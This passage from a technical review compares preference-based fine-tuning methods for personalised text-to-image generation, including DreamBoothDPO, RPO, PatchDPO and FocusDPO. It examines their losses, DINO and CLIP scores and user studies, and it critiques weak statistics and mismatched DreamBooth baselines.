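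On Stable Diffusion 2, the prompt version clearly raised the CLIP prompt score and slightly raised likeness. The likeness version improved likeness without worsening the prompt match. SDXL showed a similar pattern. But CLIP also selected the training pairs, so these scores mainly show that the training reached its target.

The user study is a better test. Ten people compared 2,000 pairs of images, each with one image from the prompt version and one from the model before preference training. They answered three questions about each pair, which gave 6,000 responses.

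| Base model | Question | Wins | Losses | No difference | Wins with ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Match with the prompt | 6.6% | 3.9% | 89.5% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Likeness | 31.7% | 28.2% | 40.1% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Overall | 23.9% | 20.1% | 56.0% | 54% |
| SDXL | Match with the prompt | 13.5% | 6.8% | 79.7% | 67% |
| SDXL | Likeness | 33.1% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 58% |
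| SDXL | Overall | 31.7% | 20.5% | 47.8% | 61% |

The paper's claim that users preferred DreamBoothDPO in a majority of cases is true only if ties are excluded. Even then, the overall preference on Stable Diffusion 2 is weak, at 54%. If the 2,000 pairs were split evenly between the two base models, that is less than two standard errors from 50% and could be due to chance, whereas the 61% on SDXL is almost five standard errors away.

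This version was meant to follow prompts better, yet people saw no difference in prompt following in 80% to 90% of pairs. Either both images already matched the prompt, or the gain in CLIP score was too small for people to notice.

Ayupov and colleagues personalised both models in the user study with SVDiff rather than DreamBooth, so the human ratings don't show whether preference training improves a DreamBooth model. The DCO experiments ran DreamBooth with LoRA on SDXL, so a later study could test this.

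DreamBoothDPO takes about 2.5 hours per subject on an H100, with one hour to generate 10,000 images and an hour and a half to train. If each round needs its own 10,000 images, the total would be closer to 3.5 hours. DreamBooth alone takes about five minutes on Stable Diffusion.

### RPO: a reward that requires both qualities

Miao, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried another way round the problem with averages. Their method, Reward Preference Optimization (RPO), combines a likeness score $I$ and a prompt score $T$ in a harmonic mean:

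$$r = \frac{1}{\lambda/I + (1-\lambda)/T}$$

This reward is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low whenever either score is low. In the paper's example, one image scores 0.9 for likeness and 0.01 for matching the prompt, and another scores 0.7 and 0.21. The ordinary average is 0.455 for both images, but the harmonic mean is 0.020 for the first and 0.323 for the second.

The difference between the harmonic and arithmetic means is smaller in practice. The scores come from ALIGN, a CLIP-like model, and RPO rescales them from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. A prompt score of 0.01 would therefore require a similarity of −0.98, which real images hardly ever have. With λ at 0.5, the harmonic mean gave a DINO image similarity of 0.652 and a CLIP text similarity of 0.314. The arithmetic mean with λ at 0.3 gave 0.638 and 0.318, so changing the weight had almost the same effect as changing the type of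 mean.

RPO trains the model on the subject and the preferences together. The original model first generates 32 images from eight prompts, such as one that puts the dog on the Moon. DreamBooth's prior preservation uses about 30 times as many. RPO pairs the generated images with photographs of the subject and uses the reward, with λ at 0, to decide which image in each pair is preferred. The loss adds a Diffusion-DPO term on these pairs to the ordinary noise-prediction error on the photographs. Every 40 updates, RPO scores the model's images for both qualities, and after 400 updates it keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. The whole process takes 5 to 20 minutes.

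The preference labels are close to coin flips. RPO draws each label at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the largest possible gap gives the better image only a 73% chance of becoming the chosen one. A gap of 0.05 gives it 51%. This may explain why the preference term added so little when Miao and colleagues tested the parts separately:

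| Training | DINO image similarity | CLIP text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.695 | 0.285 |
| With the preference term | 0.688 | 0.296 |
| With checkpoint selection | 0.575 | 0.323 |
| With both | 0.581 | 0.329 |

Most of the effect came from choosing an early checkpoint, which improved the match with the prompt but greatly reduced likeness. For their main comparison, Miao and colleagues gave likeness more weight in the selection. RPO then scored lower than DreamBooth on DINO (0.652 versus 0.668), but higher on CLIP text similarity (0.314 versus 0.305) and CLIP image similarity (0.833 versus 0.803).

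Without the term that trains on the photographs, Diffusion-DPO produced a model that followed prompts well, with a CLIP text similarity of 0.334. But the model's DINO score fell to 0.338, so it had largely lost the ability to reproduce the subject. DreamBoothDPO also lacks this term, but it starts with a model already personalised to the subject.

### PatchDPO: scoring parts of an image

*PatchDPO* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) scores small patches of each image, because a label for the whole image can't show that a picture of a dog, for example, is accurate except for one leg. ToPO also addresses this problem. PatchDPO's base model is IP-Adapter-Plus, an improved version of IP-Adapter, running on SDXL.

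For the training data, an ordinary text-to-image model drew objects on simple backgrounds, and IP-Adapter-Plus generated new images of them. The quality of a generated patch is its similarity to the closest patch anywhere in the reference image, and PatchDPO scores the reference patches against the generated image in the same way. With these scores, $p_{\text{gen}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, scaled from 0 to 1, the loss is

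$$L = \lVert p_{\text{gen}} \odot (\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{gen}}))\rVert^2 + \lVert (1-p_{\text{ref}}) \odot (\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref}}))\rVert^2$$

where $x_{\text{gen}}$ and $x_{\text{ref}}$ are noisy versions of the two images and ⊙ multiplies each patch by its weight. Suppose the head scores 0.9 and the leg 0.2 in both images. After squaring, the generated head has a weight of 0.81 and the generated leg only 0.04. The leg in the reference image has a weight of 0.64, so the model learns the leg mostly from there.

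Despite its name, PatchDPO is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. It has no rejected images and no frozen reference model, and bad patches count for less instead of pushing the model away. Huang and colleagues compared it with two simpler losses on the same images:

| Training of IP-Adapter-Plus | DINO image similarity | CLIP text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 0.281 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.708 | 0.292 |
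| Diffusion-DPO | 0.676 | 0.284 |
| PatchDPO | 0.727 | 0.292 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly half of the gain in likeness and all of the gain in text similarity. Diffusion-DPO made likeness worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to judging each image as a whole. PatchDPO scores clearly higher than DreamBooth on likeness, but lower than DreamBooth's 0.305 on text similarity. It needs training only once for all subjects, which takes 30,000 updates on eight processors.

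### FocusDPO: several subjects at once

A model can also mix up several subjects in one image, for example by giving the cat the dog's markings. *FocusDPO* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the preference pairs but concentrates the loss on the areas where such errors occur.

The preference dataset starts with pairs of FLUX.1 images that show the same subjects in different settings. Good pairs were selected by hand. One image in each pair is the reference and the other is the chosen image. The rejected image is a copy of the chosen one with the subjects repainted and the background unchanged. The dataset has 10,000 examples, half with one subject and half with several. Because the chosen and rejected images differ only in the subjects, comparing them isolates likeness better than comparing two separately generated images would.

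FocusDPO uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with a mask over the noise-prediction errors. At each noise level, it finds the parts of the subjects that do not yet correspond well to the reference image. If these cover more than a tenth of the subject area, the loss uses only them. Otherwise, it also gives weight to finely detailed parts of the subjects, such as faces and textures.

Jin and colleagues tested FocusDPO on UNO, a model based on FLUX.1 that accepts several reference images and needs no training for each subject. All scores are from DreamBench.

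| Training of UNO | DINO, one subject | CLIP text, one subject | DINO, several subjects | CLIP text, several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.304 | 0.542 | 0.322 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.761 | 0.299 | 0.542 | 0.321 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.764 | 0.301 | 0.545 | 0.322 |
| FocusDPO | 0.802 | 0.316 | 0.570 | 0.328 |

DreamBooth scored 0.430 on DINO with several subjects. With one subject, FocusDPO applied to IP-Adapter-Plus scored 0.751 and PatchDPO scored 0.727 on the same base model, but the two methods used different training images.

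Supervised fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO barely changed UNO, although they used the same data as FocusDPO. The published learning rate of $10^{-8}$ is very low for LoRA, which could be the reason. But if FocusDPO used the same rate, its much larger gain is hard to explain, because a mask doesn't make the updates larger. The main experiments for PatchDPO and FocusDPO include no human ratings.

### Models that need no training for each subject

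UNO and similar models convert the reference image into a latent and process it together with the noisy latent, so the network can use the subject's details while it generates. The developer does the compute-heavy training instead of the user. *SwiftPie* (2026), which generates a personalised image in a single step, criticises fine-tuning for taking minutes per subject, whereas DreamBoothDPO takes hours.

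These models are strongest with one subject. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *PSR*, describe FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit as already impressive with a single subject, but on the paper's own benchmark FLUX.1 Kontext's consistency score was 0.497 overall and 0.373 with four subjects. *PSR* improves such models with reinforcement learning. A detector crops each subject from the generated and reference images, and the reward is the average similarity between matching crops.

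Preference data may not be necessary to improve likeness. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CopyCat*, give UNO a single image as both the reference and the target, and train a small LoRA for four updates, which takes about three seconds. They do this once, and the improvement carries over to other subjects. UNO's DINO score rose from 0.754 to 0.800, almost the same as with FocusDPO, but its CLIP text similarity fell slightly, from 0.302 to 0.300, while FocusDPO raised it to 0.316. Zheng and colleagues could not compare the two directly because the FocusDPO model isn't public.

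Some of these likeness scores are suspiciously high. Real photographs of the same subject in DreamBench have an average DINO similarity of 0.774 to each other. A generated image of that subject in a new setting shouldn't resemble the photographs more than they resemble one another, unless the model has copied a pose or viewpoint. The test procedure may also explain the high scores. PatchDPO scored 0.727 when Huang and colleagues compared its output with every photograph of the subject, but 0.831 in a version of the test with only one photograph per subject.

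Training for each subject can still be competitive. *Stencil* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 updates. At generation time, the larger Stable Diffusion 3 Medium draws the scene, and the fine-tuned model then redraws the subject in it. This takes about 0.1 processor hours per subject, half as much as DreamBooth. The two methods had similar DINO scores (0.671 for Stencil and 0.668 for DreamBooth), but the 30 people in a user study preferred Stencil for likeness 78% of the time and DreamBooth 15%. DINO scores can therefore fail to reflect clear differences in likeness.

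### DreamBooth as a baseline

The papers on RPO, PatchDPO, FocusDPO, Stencil and Query-Kontext (2025) all list the same scores for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion, taken from the original 2022 paper. Query-Kontext, a general model for generating and editing images, scores 0.786 on DINO and 0.307 on CLIP text similarity.

| Method | Image model | Training per subject | DINO | CLIP text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
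| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion | 1,000 updates | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| RPO | Stable Diffusion | 400 updates | 0.652 | 0.314 |
| Stencil | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 | 100 updates | 0.671 | 0.328 |
| PatchDPO | SDXL | None | 0.727 | 0.292 |
| UNO | FLUX.1 | None | 0.760 | 0.304 |
| UNO with FocusDPO | FLUX.1 | None | 0.802 | 0.316 |

The methods with the highest likeness scores also use the newest image models, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model using this table. DreamBooth on FLUX.1 might score much higher than 0.668. To test whether a method improves on simple fine-tuning, researchers should therefore rerun DreamBooth on the same image model.

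Even a well-run DreamBooth no longer represents the best specialised methods, and the 2026 MaPO paper does not include a model like UNO in its comparisons. *DSH-Bench* (2026) is a better test of current methods. It evaluates 19 models, including DreamBooth, UNO, FLUX.1 Kontext and Google's Nano-Banana, on 459 subject images and 5,508 prompts.
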